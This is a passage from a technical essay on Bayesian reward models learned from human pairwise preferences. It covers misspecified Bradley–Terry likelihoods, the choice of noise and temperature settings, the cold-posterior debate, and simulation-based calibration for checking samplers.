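*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) extends the theorem to observations that need not be independent, such as the copied labels. J is then the variance of the total gradient divided by n. With four copies of each judgement, V is 0.19 and J is 0.75, so the variance of the estimate is four times the posterior variance.

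The divided population can produce the opposite error, a posterior that is too wide. If the 100 people are the only ones whose preferences matter, asking them all again will give exactly 75 votes for A. The estimate does not vary, so J is zero, but the posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.23. The same posterior has the correct width for 100 identical people who each choose A at random with probability 0.75.

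Even with independent labels, J and V can differ. For a reward with one weight, let d be the feature difference in a pair, q the fitted probability of a choice and p the true one. Then

J − V = E[d²(p − q)(1 − 2q)].

If people are less consistent than the fitted model predicts on pairs with large feature differences, J tends to exceed V and the intervals are too narrow. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a preference for medium length, V is 0.49 and J is 0.45, so the interval for the slope is about 5% too wide for how much the estimate varies. Correcting the width would not correct the slope, which is also wrong.

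The theorem requires a single best setting of the parameters, which a network with interchangeable hidden units does not have. It therefore applies most directly to rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) adds that when the true model is unknown, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the sandwich. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) stresses that a credible region's actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from its nominal level.

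### Exact inference with the wrong model of people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested wrong choice models without any sampling error. They simulated people acting in small random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were only 64 possible reward functions, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

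The simulated people had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and attention only to the best moment of an experience. The researchers compared inference that assumed the correct bias with inference that assumed Boltzmann choice, the version of Bradley–Terry for choosing among actions. They scored each posterior by the log probability it assigned to the true reward.

Assuming Boltzmann choice for people with other biases could give a worse score than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann model attributes this choice to the rewards and infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

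When the model included the correct bias, most types of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, at least at some settings. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all of them, so their behaviour provided only 0.004 nats of information about the reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead provided 0.696 nats, about half of the maximum. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better inference than the Boltzmann assumption.

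Inference in the small environments was exact, so these demonstrations show that a posterior can be worse than the prior even when it is calculated perfectly. Because they were simulated, they do not show how large the error is when real people compare answers.

### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a violation of the Bradley–Terry assumptions that is likely when people judge complicated answers. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are the true reward gap times an attention factor, plus a default tendency. The attention factor is low when a difference is hard to notice, so a vote near 50–50 can mean either that two answers are almost equally good or that people missed an important difference.

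A scalar reward can reproduce such votes only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. This holds if attention is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, but it generally fails if attention varies between pairs. In Xing's main example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people easily see that B is better than C but find A's advantages harder to notice. The table uses log odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, with all three pairs equally common.

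| Pair | True reward gap | People who choose the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward ranks B above A. If developers collect 10,000 comparisons whose results match these percentages and use a wide prior, the posterior probability that A is better than B is about 2 in 100,000, although 60% of the people who compared them chose A.

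Xing also proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Many combinations of the three produce exactly the same probabilities, so neither more labels of the same kind nor a richer reward model can determine which is right. A prior can favour one combination, but the labels cannot confirm it.

Xing then tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 non-tied votes. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was correct. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence (p = 0.06). The result does not show that limited attention caused the cycles, since pooling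 votes from different people and prompts can also create them.

### The case for Bradley–Terry as a ranking tool

In the Chatbot Arena data, the best scalar score lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares, and part of that loss was sampling noise. The Bradley–Terry formula was therefore close, though not exact, for ranking language models. A correct ranking also doesn't require a logistic curve. If everyone shares one reward and choices follow any other increasing curve, answers with higher rewards still win more often against the same opponents, so a Bradley–Terry fit to equally frequent pairs puts them in the right order.

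*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if the process that produces the data draws the chosen and rejected answers independently for each prompt. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency among the chosen answers and its frequency among the rejected ones. Pairs in which someone edited a bad answer to make a good one strongly violate this independence, so the model may not fit them.

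They also tested what happens when no Bradley–Terry reward exists. They started with simulated choice probabilities that followed the model exactly, then altered them so that the model was wrong but its best-fitting reward stayed the same. They trained a small network on each version.

| Comparisons | Reward error, model correct | Reward error, model wrong | Probability error, model correct | Probability error, model wrong |
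|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward error, the typical distance from the best-fitting reward, fell in both cases. With the wrong model, however, predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons. A posterior would have narrowed steadily over the same range.

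The approximation can also be useful on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear rewards on a frozen language model's features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. These rewards agreed with another reward model's labels on 74% to 82% of the test pairs.

This is a good defence of Bradley–Terry for choosing between answers, provided that the comparisons resemble the intended use and attention does not vary too much. It has little bearing on the width of the posterior. Penalising uncertain rewards and selecting informative questions both require accurate estimates of the size and uncertainty of reward gaps, and a correct ranking does not guarantee either.

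### Remedies and what they assume

Some remedies collect more information from each judgement. People often say how much better one answer is than another, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a likelihood for these graded choices. It divides the range of possible reward gaps at thresholds learned from the data. The probability of a grade at or below k is σ(ζ_k − gap), where ζ_k is the k-th threshold. With thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a gap of 1 gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better" and 20% of "about equal".

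Graded answers can reveal a divided population, because 75 votes for "much better" and 25 for "much worse" differ from 100 mild opinions. But this likelihood can't represent that split with a single reward gap. It still assumes one scalar reward, a logistic curve and the same thresholds for everyone. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if a solution puts every training example in the right interval, the rewards and thresholds can grow without limit. A prior or penalty then has to determine their size, as with ordinary Bradley–Terry.

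*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models each answer's rating as a distribution, which can have two peaks when people disagree. The probability of choosing A over B is the probability that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. This model includes Bradley–Terry as a special case but assumes that the two ratings are independent. Suppose strict judges rate A at 2 and B at 1, while an equal number of lenient judges rate A at 4 and B at 3. Every judge prefers A, but A's rating is higher in only 75% of independent draws.

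Another option is to model the judges. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a quality parameter for each rater, so careless raters have less influence. This requires developers to record who gave each label. If the model still has one reward for everyone, a careful rater with minority tastes can look like a poor one. Xing suggests also recording response times. In a task where people compared the angles of two bars, they were slower when the difference was small. Response time provided 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself provided only 0.0001. Response time may not work the same way for long written answers.

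Other remedies keep the likelihood and adjust the width of the posterior. A bagged posterior resamples the comparisons with replacement many times, computes a posterior for each resampled dataset and pools the results. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, give its covariance when each resampled dataset is as large as the original:

(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹JV⁻¹)/n.

The covariance of the bagged posterior, which averages the posteriors from resampled datasets, includes the sandwich covariance, so its intervals around θ* are conservative. If the model is correct, the bagged posterior's standard deviation is about 41% too large, though a different resample size can correct this. Running MCMC on every resampled dataset is often infeasible, so Fan and colleagues use variational inference instead, which again assumes a fixed form for each posterior.

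The covariance formula also assumes independent observations. In the example of copied labels, resampling all 400 labels separately gives a standard deviation of 0.16, still below the correct 0.23. Resampling the 100 original judgements, with their copies attached, gives 0.26, but developers can do this only if they know which labels are copies.

Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 also widens the posterior. A power of one quarter exactly corrects for the fourfold copying. Wu and Martin compared four methods for choosing this power from the data, and the one that directly calibrates how often intervals contain θ* was the most reliable. In some of their examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of them. A single power also rescales the information about every weight equally, so it cannot correct intervals that are too narrow for one reward gap and too wide for another. In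 Xing's example, a smaller power would make the posterior less certain that B is better than A, but its peak would still be at weights that rank B above A.

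## How assumed noise and temperature set the width of the reward posterior

Even if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, someone still has to supply the value of β. A higher assumed β (a lower preference temperature, 1/β) makes each answer count as stronger evidence about the reward, so a wrong value gives the posterior the wrong width.

### What one comparison adds

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and let d be the difference between the features of two options. The model predicts that people pick the first option with probability p = σ(βw·d). The gradient of the log-likelihood is β(1 − p)d if they pick the first option and −βpd if they pick the second. Differentiating again gives −β²p(1 − p)ddᵀ in both cases. The whole dataset therefore adds

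β² Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ

to the precision that the prior already provides. *The Missing Coefficients* derives the same expression with β absorbed into the weights.

Because of the factor ddᵀ, a comparison gives information only about features that differ between the options. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the model predicts an even split, and it falls to about 0.01 when the model predicts 99% agreement. β enters as a square, so if the fitted probabilities stay the same, doubling β quadruples the precision and halves every standard deviation due to the data.

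The answers affect this formula only through p. An answer that contradicts all the others moves the posterior's peak, but it doesn't raise the noise level set by β.

If the size of the rewards is fixed, p also changes with β. For a reward gap of 1, one comparison adds 0.06 to the precision at β = 0.5 and 0.20 at β = 1. The added precision peaks at 0.44 near β = 2.4 and falls to 0.17 at β = 5, because the answer is then almost certain in advance under the model. A surprising answer at high β can still change the odds between two rewards by a large factor.

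### Two rewards on a fixed scale

Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, A and B, with equal prior probability. Option 1 is better than option 2 by 1 under A and worse by 1 under B. Each vote for option 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by σ(β)/σ(−β) = e^β, and each vote for option 2 divides them by the same factor. After six votes for option 1 and four for option 2, the odds are e^(2β).

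| Assumed choice model | Odds of A after one vote for option 1 | Odds of A after six votes to four | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| β = 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| β = 5 | 148 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| β = 5, with 10% random answers | 17 to 1 | 280 to 1 | 99.6% |

A is the more probable reward in every row, so a method that returns only the best-fitting reward would return A each time. But the confidence in A goes from a weak preference to near certainty on the same ten votes.

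The error also affects how many questions a program asks. With β = 5, a program that stops once one reward reaches 99% posterior probability stops after the first answer. If people actually pick the better option only 60% of the time, it selects the wrong reward in 40% of runs.

The ten votes are evidence against β = 5. Averaged over the two rewards, the probability of this exact sequence of votes is about 0.0008 at β = 0.5 and one in a billion at β = 5. But this average is p(D), the constant that cancels in Metropolis–Hastings, so developers can't detect the problem from a chain run at β = 5. If they instead treat β as unknown and give 0.5, 1 and 5 equal prior probability, β = 5 has almost no posterior probability and reward A has 78%.

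### An allowance for random answers

The last row of the table adds an error floor. With probability 0.9 a person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and with probability 0.1 the person answers at random:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9σ(β(r(A) − r(B))) + 0.05.

Paul Christiano and colleagues used this allowance in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained neural reward models on comparisons of short video clips. They used it because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better, while the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. With the floor of 0.05, one vote can multiply the odds by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19, whatever the value of β.

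Later work has often kept the formula but dropped the floor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites the 2017 paper for the standard preference model and writes it without a floor or a β.

The 10% figure is itself an assumption. It limits predicted agreement to 95%, so if 99 out of 100 people prefer A, the likelihood keeps rising with the reward gap, and only the prior limits the gap's size. The same figure keeps the predicted probability of either choice above 5%, so the likelihood never approaches zero, however large the gap. With a flat prior, the posterior then can't be normalized, even when people disagree.

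Random answers distort the estimated size of reward gaps much more than they distort rankings. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations with moderate noise that replacing 30% of outcomes with random choices hardly affected how well the model ranked the items. But if 88% of people would have picked the better of two options, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices lowers that share to about 77%. A plain Bradley–Terry fit with β = 1 then still ranks the two options correctly but estimates the reward gap between them as 1.2 instead of 2.

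### When the reward scale is free

Most reward models don't fix the size of the rewards in advance. Suppose 75 out of 100 people prefer A to B, and the unknown is the reward gap itself. The table gives the posterior's peak and standard deviation for three values of β.

| β | Flat prior | Prior N(0, 1) | Predicted preference for A under N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 0.72 | 62% |
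| 1 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.04 ± 0.22 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.22 ± 0.046 | 0.22 ± 0.046 | 75% |

With a flat prior, β only sets the scale of the rewards. As β increases, the posterior's peak and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, and the predicted share of people who prefer A is 75% in all three rows. The likelihood depends on β and the rewards only through their product, so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves it unchanged, and no number of comparisons can separate β from the scale of the rewards.

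Many papers leave out β because setting it to 1 is a harmless convention when fitting a single best reward with no prior. With a prior, the choice of β matters because the prior makes some reward sizes more probable than others. At β = 0.2, a 75% preference requires a reward gap of 5.5, which is very improbable under N(0, 1). The prior pulls the gap down to 2.5, and the predicted preference falls to 62%.

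Setting β to 0.2 with a prior standard deviation of 1 gives the same predictions as setting β to 1 with a prior standard deviation of 0.2. A developer who leaves out β therefore still assumes a noise level through the width of the prior. For example, in the earlier network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the unscaled weight prior with β = 1 is equivalent to the scaled prior with β = 64.

The units also matter to anyone who compares the uncertainty with a fixed threshold. If developers reject answers whose reward gap has a standard deviation above 0.5, they will reject this answer at β = 0.2 and accept it at β = 1, even though the 100 votes are the same.

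### Fixing the scale

β becomes measurable once something else fixes the size of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* requires the weights to be nonnegative and to add up to 1. If the comparisons also vary in enough directions, the choice probabilities determine both the weights and the temperature.

When the reward scale is fixed, setting β = 1 is a strong assumption about how noisy people's choices are. The paper also rescales the feature differences in each pair so that the largest is 1, which keeps the reward gap between −1 and 1. With β = 1, the model could then predict no preference stronger than 73% to 27%, even for a pair on which 95% of people agreed.

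Developers can also fix the scale through calibration, in which they tell people which reward to pursue and observe how often they choose correctly. If 75 out of 100 people pick an option that is better by exactly 1, the best estimate of β is 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23. That error carries over to later inferences. If a second pair with an unknown gap also splits 75 to 25, its estimated gap is 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with 0.21 if the estimated β were treated as exact.

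### Fitted, default and true β

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much calibration helps. The experiment used a grid of 100 tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four values formed a vector of length 1, which fixed the scale. The researchers represented the possible vectors with 1,000 points and calculated the posterior over them exactly, so there was no sampling error.

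Simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a path, comparing two paths, or stopping a robot partway. For calibration, each person answered five questions under each of four known rewards. The program then computed the posterior from five more answers about an unknown reward, using the fitted β, the default of 1, or the true value. The main measure was regret, the share of achievable reward lost by acting on the posterior's average reward.

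The fitted β performed about as well as the true one. Both did far better than the default of β = 1 when people were much noisier than that value implies. The default increased regret only slightly when people were more reliable than it implies.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. The second is that the posterior becomes more concentrated as the assumed β rises. At β = 0 the person's answers have no effect, and as β grows without limit, the posterior keeps only rewards that make every choice optimal. The third is that if a person picks an option that is worse by Δ under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). With Δ = 1, this bound is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5, so at high β a few mistakes can nearly rule out the true reward.

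Their first proposition says that if people never make mistakes, the true reward is a best-fitting reward at any β. The proof appears to overlook the denominator of the choice formula. After one comparison, for example, the likelihood is highest for the weights that point exactly along the feature difference, but the true weights may point elsewhere. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the best-fitting reward can stay the same while the posterior narrows, as it does in the example with ten votes.

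Underestimating β can also make the learned reward values less accurate. When Ghosal and colleagues measured squared error in the reward values instead of regret, the default β did worse than the fitted β for reliable people too. They attribute the difference to constant shifts in the reward, which need not change behaviour. Another likely cause is that a wide posterior over vectors of length 1 has an average much shorter than 1. That average can point in the right direction, and so produce good behaviour, while its values are too small. Developers who use the size or spread of the rewards therefore cannot rely on the advice to guess a low β.

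### People who are biased as well as noisy

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with some of the biases that Chan and colleagues had studied. Fitting β reduced regret for people who were short-sighted or attended mainly to the best moment of an experience. For one combination of these two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the bias. For short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β to 0.5 brought the result closer to that of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made the result worse.

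Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about how events would turn out. The best β for them differed greatly from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. A stable β did not guarantee success either. For extremely short-sighted people, the best β was nearly the same under every reward and the formula described their behaviour well, but almost every reward explained that behaviour equally well.

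The researchers then tested seven real people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the figure on the screen move six times a second and keep sliding if nobody pressed a key. A fitted β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

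The study is limited evidence about reward models, which learn mostly from comparisons. Comparing coloured paths under a stated scoring rule is much easier than judging two long essays. Regret is also a poor test of the posterior's width, because the posterior's mean reward can produce the right behaviour with almost any spread around it. The study supports measuring β where people find the task hard, but it does not show how wide a posterior based on real comparisons should be.

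### One β for every person and every question

A single β also assumes that all raters are equally noisy. Suppose careful raters have β = 2 and careless raters have β = 0.5. For a reward gap of 1, careful raters pick the better option 88% of the time and careless raters 62%. Pooled in equal numbers, they look like one group with β = 1.1. Now suppose careless raters judge one pair 100 times and careful raters judge another pair 100 times, with a true gap of 1 in both. If both groups choose at these rates, a model with β = 1.1 would estimate the gaps at about 0.45 and 1.8.

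| Raters | Gap with each group's own β | Gap with the pooled β |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1.0 ± 0.41 | 0.45 ± 0.19 |
| Careful | 1.0 ± 0.15 | 1.8 ± 0.28 |

These figures assume a flat prior and vote shares equal to their expected values. With the pooled β, both estimates are almost three standard deviations from the true values, in opposite directions. The pair with the less reliable raters has the narrower posterior.

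*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotations that reflect similar values. On Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, plots of observed choices against predicted probabilities within each group had an average slope of 1.00, which is ideal, compared with 1.13 for a model trained only on majority labels. Accuracy rose from 61% to 64%.

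These results concern predicted choices, which depend only on the ratio of reward to temperature. In this model the reward can also vary between groups, so a group with weak preferences and a group that chooses noisily can make similar choices. Parappan and Henao fit each temperature as a single number, so their model does not represent uncertainty about it.

Noise can also differ between questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the choice formula by assuming that people settle for good enough options, whose reward falls short of the best available by ε on average. The Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy of all choice patterns with that shortfall, meaning that it adds no further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

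This derivation justifies the shape of the formula but not a constant β, because someone who accepts the same shortfall ε has a different β when the gap between the options changes. If ε is 0.25 and one option is better by 1, people pick the worse one 25% of the time, so β is 1.10. If the gap is 4, they pick the worse one 6% of the time, so β is 0.68.

Jeon and colleagues also tested a wrong noise setting for a person's choice between turning a robot off and correcting its path. This choice can reveal something about the reward. When simulated people chose at random, a program that treated their choices as meaningful ended up with a badly distorted posterior and high regret. When they chose with some care, misjudging how much care they took hardly changed the posterior. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, too, the harmful mistake was treating noise as meaningful.

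Data cleaning changes β too. Suppose two people judge each pair independently, and developers keep the pair only if they agree. If each person prefers A with probability σ(x), the share of kept pairs that favour A is

σ(x)² / (σ(x)² + σ(−x)²) = σ(2x).

Keeping only the comparisons on which two people agree exactly doubles β. A 73% preference becomes 88% in the filtered data, even though each person is no more reliable than before. Requiring three people to agree would triple β. A β measured before filtering is therefore too low for the filtered data, and one fitted to the filtered data overstates how reliable a single person is.

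### Inferring the temperature together with the reward

The most direct remedy is to give β a prior and sample it by MCMC along with the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* does this with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of HMC that sets its own trajectory length. The log temperature has a normal prior with mean log 2 and standard deviation 1, which gives β a 95% range from about 0.07 to 3.6. Averaging over the temperature then makes the uncertainty about the weights include the uncertainty about noise.

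In simulations that drew both the weights and the choices from the model's assumptions, 90% intervals for the weights divided by the temperature contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is good evidence that the sampler and the code work, but only weak evidence that the comparisons revealed the temperature, because intervals from the prior alone had similar widths and coverage. Coverage fell in some settings when the data came from a different prior.

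With few comparisons, joint inference mostly replaces one assumed value of β with an assumed range. This is still an improvement because the reported uncertainty then includes some doubt about how reliable people are. More data can narrow the range, but only because the weights have a fixed total. In a reward network with a free scale, a prior on β and a prior on the weights would both apply to the same unknown product of β and the reward scale.

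### The cold-posterior dispute

Posterior temperature, T, is a different setting. Parallel tempering raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T. For the 75 votes out of 100, with β = 1 and a flat prior, setting T to 0.25 has the same effect as using four copies of each label. The peak stays at 1.10 and the standard deviation halves to 0.12. Doubling β also gives a standard deviation of 0.12, but moves the peak to 0.55. When the reward scale is fixed, the effects of changing T and β can be impossible to distinguish. In the example with two rewards, β = 1 with T = 0.2 gives the same odds of 22,000 to 1 as β = 5 with T = 1.

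Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) started a long debate about temperature with *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled networks for the same two tasks as the 2021 HMC run, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. At T = 1, which gives the true posterior, the sampled networks predicted worse on both tasks than a single network trained in the ordinary way. "Cold" posteriors, with T below 1, did much better. On the photographs, predictions improved clearly below T = 0.1 and were still better at T = 0.0001 than at T = 1. On the reviews, the best values of T were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

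Setting T below 1 is equivalent to counting every data point 1/T times and raising the prior to the power 1/T. If the prior and the likelihood are right, this should make predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues found that it improved them, and considered the sampler, the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. Using diagnostics, they found the simulation accurate even though they used minibatch samplers. On artificial data drawn from the model, the minibatch sampler agreed with HMC and both predicted best at T = 1.

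Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, attribute the problem mostly to the noise that the likelihood assumes. In regression, the modeller specifies the measurement noise. The usual likelihood for classification has no such setting, so it treats carefully checked labels and careless ones the same way. If every set of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, observing one label among 100 classes raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/101 (about 2%). The labels in CIFAR-10 are almost free of errors, so a model that assumes this much noise will fit them too loosely.

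Kapoor and colleagues show that data augmentation, or training on randomly altered images, softens the likelihood further, and that a cold posterior compensates. A likelihood whose noise level they could set directly matched or exceeded the results of cooling. They also report that Izmailov and colleagues, in their HMC study, found no cold-posterior effect in any of the original cases once they left out augmentation.

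Adlam and colleagues, as described by Kapoor and colleagues, provide the clearest evidence that inference need not be at fault. In Gaussian process regression, where the posterior can be calculated exactly, the cold-posterior effect still appears if the assumed noise is wrong.

In the two-reward example, suppose people have β = 5 and reward A is true, so they pick option 1 99.3% of the time, but the model uses β = 1. After one vote for option 1, the exact posterior gives A a probability of 73% and predicts a 61% chance that the next person will pick option 1. With T = 0.2, these rise to 99.3% and 73%. The colder posterior predicts better, although the calculation at T = 1 was exact. The error is in the assumed β, but someone who looked only at the predictions might blame the sampler.

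Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with each of those three factors alone. Curation means keeping only examples on which labellers agree, the same filter that doubles β in preference data. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect implies underfitting, whatever its cause. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) nearly matches a cold posterior at T = 1 by using a prior that favours confident predictions, so assumptions about noise can also enter through the prior. Sommer and Rügamer conclude that much of the effect comes from augmentation and the choice of likelihood rather than a flawed target distribution.

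In reward models, a wrong noise assumption can look like a sampling problem. Image labels were cleaner than the likelihood assumed, which favoured T below 1. That result doesn't justify cooling a reward posterior, because human preferences may be noisier than β = 1 implies, in which case a temperature above 1 would predict better.

Tempering can also enter a sampler by accident. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that sampled neural networks at T below 1, and in two of them the low temperature originally came from an unintended feature of the code. One of those two used T = 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045, which makes the standard deviations of a roughly normal posterior about 15 times too small. A reader who knew only that the uncertainty came from MCMC would have no reason to suspect this.

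Some researchers apply the exponent 1/T only to the likelihood, and others also apply it to the prior. The difference matters most for features that never varied in the data. In the earlier example, where the new feature's weight had a prior standard deviation of 1, the answer with invented citations scored −0.24 and the safe answer scored 0.8. If T = 0.01 applies only to the likelihood, the new weight keeps its standard deviation of 1 and the answer with invented citations scores about 0. If it applies to the whole posterior, every standard deviation shrinks tenfold, even for the new weight, which the data tell us nothing about. The answer with invented citations then scores 1.78 and ranks above the safe answer, at 0.98.

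## How to test each layer

If a bug makes the code sample the posterior at the wrong temperature, every chain converges to the same wrong distribution and R-hat stays near 1. To find such an error, developers need datasets with a known true reward, which they can simulate.

### Simulation-based calibration

One simulated dataset is not enough. A correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20, while an interval three times too wide almost never misses it, so a faulty program can look better than a correct one. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the test many times and take a new true value from the prior each time. For a reward model, simulation-based calibration (SBC) has five steps:

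1. Draw the network's weights from the prior and treat the resulting reward function as the truth.
2. For each pair of answers in the real dataset, simulate a choice with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated choices with the settings of the real run, and keep 99 draws that are far enough apart to be nearly independent.
4. Pick a quantity, such as the reward gap between two answers, and count how many of the 99 draws fall below its true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
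5. Start again from step 1, say 400 times, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally likely, because drawing a reward from the prior and then simulating choices produces the same joint distribution as drawing the choices first and then a reward from their posterior. The true reward is therefore one more draw from the posterior, equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the other 99 draws. With 20 bins, each bin should hold about 20 ranks, and a count below 10 or above 32 would be unusual.

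The shape of the histogram shows the type of error. If the sampled posteriors are too wide, the ranks collect in the middle. In the earlier minibatch example, the larger step size made the standard deviation 3.5 times too large. An error of that size in every simulated dataset would put 62% of the ranks in the middle fifth instead of 20%. If the sampled posteriors are too narrow, the ranks collect at the two ends. At the accidental temperature of 0.0045, 93% of the ranks would fall in the lowest or highest tenth.

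SBC can also reveal when the chains have missed a mode, even if R-hat is about 1. With the two rewards that explain the same choices, this would happen if all the chains for a dataset settled in one mode, chosen at random. Half the time, the true reward would be in the other mode and get a rank of 0 or 99, so each of the two outermost bins would hold about 110 ranks instead of 20. This works only if the chains' starting points do not depend on the true reward.

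In Talts and colleagues' tests on a simple linear regression, HMC passed and a variational method failed badly. HMC failed on a model whose posterior narrows into a funnel, but passed after they rewrote the model in an equivalent form that is easier to sample.

All of these tests check only the computation. SBC simulates people who choose by the sampler's assumed formula, with the same β, so it passes even if real people choose differently. In Xing's example of limited attention, the Bradley–Terry posterior would have put almost all its probability on the wrong ranking even with a perfect SBC result. SBC also draws the simulated rewards from the prior, so it cannot show that the prior is sensible. It cannot be run with a flat prior, because there is no distribution to draw from.

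### What to rank, and which datasets to simulate

Suppose a bug makes the sampler ignore the choices and return draws from the prior. The true reward also comes from the prior, so its rank is still uniform and the test passes. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) recommends also ranking the log-likelihood, which depends on both the reward and the choices. With 100 comparisons of one pair and an N(0, 1) prior on the reward gap, the true gap would on average fit the simulated choices better than about 90% of the prior draws, so the log-likelihood ranks would cluster at the high end.

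The same blind spot affects coverage tests on parameters, including the one in *The Missing Coefficients*.

Another difficulty is that the prior may generate datasets unlike the real one. Reward gaps of 32 are common under the unscaled network prior described earlier, so simulated people would almost never disagree. A sampler might work on those datasets and fail on real choices, or the reverse. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) add in *Posterior SBC* that errors in opposite directions can cancel when the test averages over the whole prior.

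In their alternative, developers draw a reward from the posterior for the real data, use it to simulate a second set of choices, and run the sampler on the real and simulated choices together. If the sampler is exact, the first draw should again take every rank among the new draws equally often. Säilynoja and colleagues tried this on a model of 50 groups with five observations each. The posterior version revealed a fault that ordinary SBC missed even after many repetitions.

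The first draw has to come from the sampler under test. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased sampler would stay consistent with itself as data are added, but a sampler that misses a mode can. If every chain starts from the same trained network and settles on the mode that rewards length, the simulated choices will follow that reward, the new chains will settle on it again, and the ranks will be uniform. Ordinary SBC would detect this because it draws its true rewards from the prior.

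Both versions require many runs. At five minutes per run, as for Bayesian REX, 400 repetitions would take about 33 hours, or less if split across machines. The 2021 HMC run on image networks takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times. Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations can catch gross errors. Developers of large models can at least test the same code on a small network.

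### Predictive checks and held-out calibration

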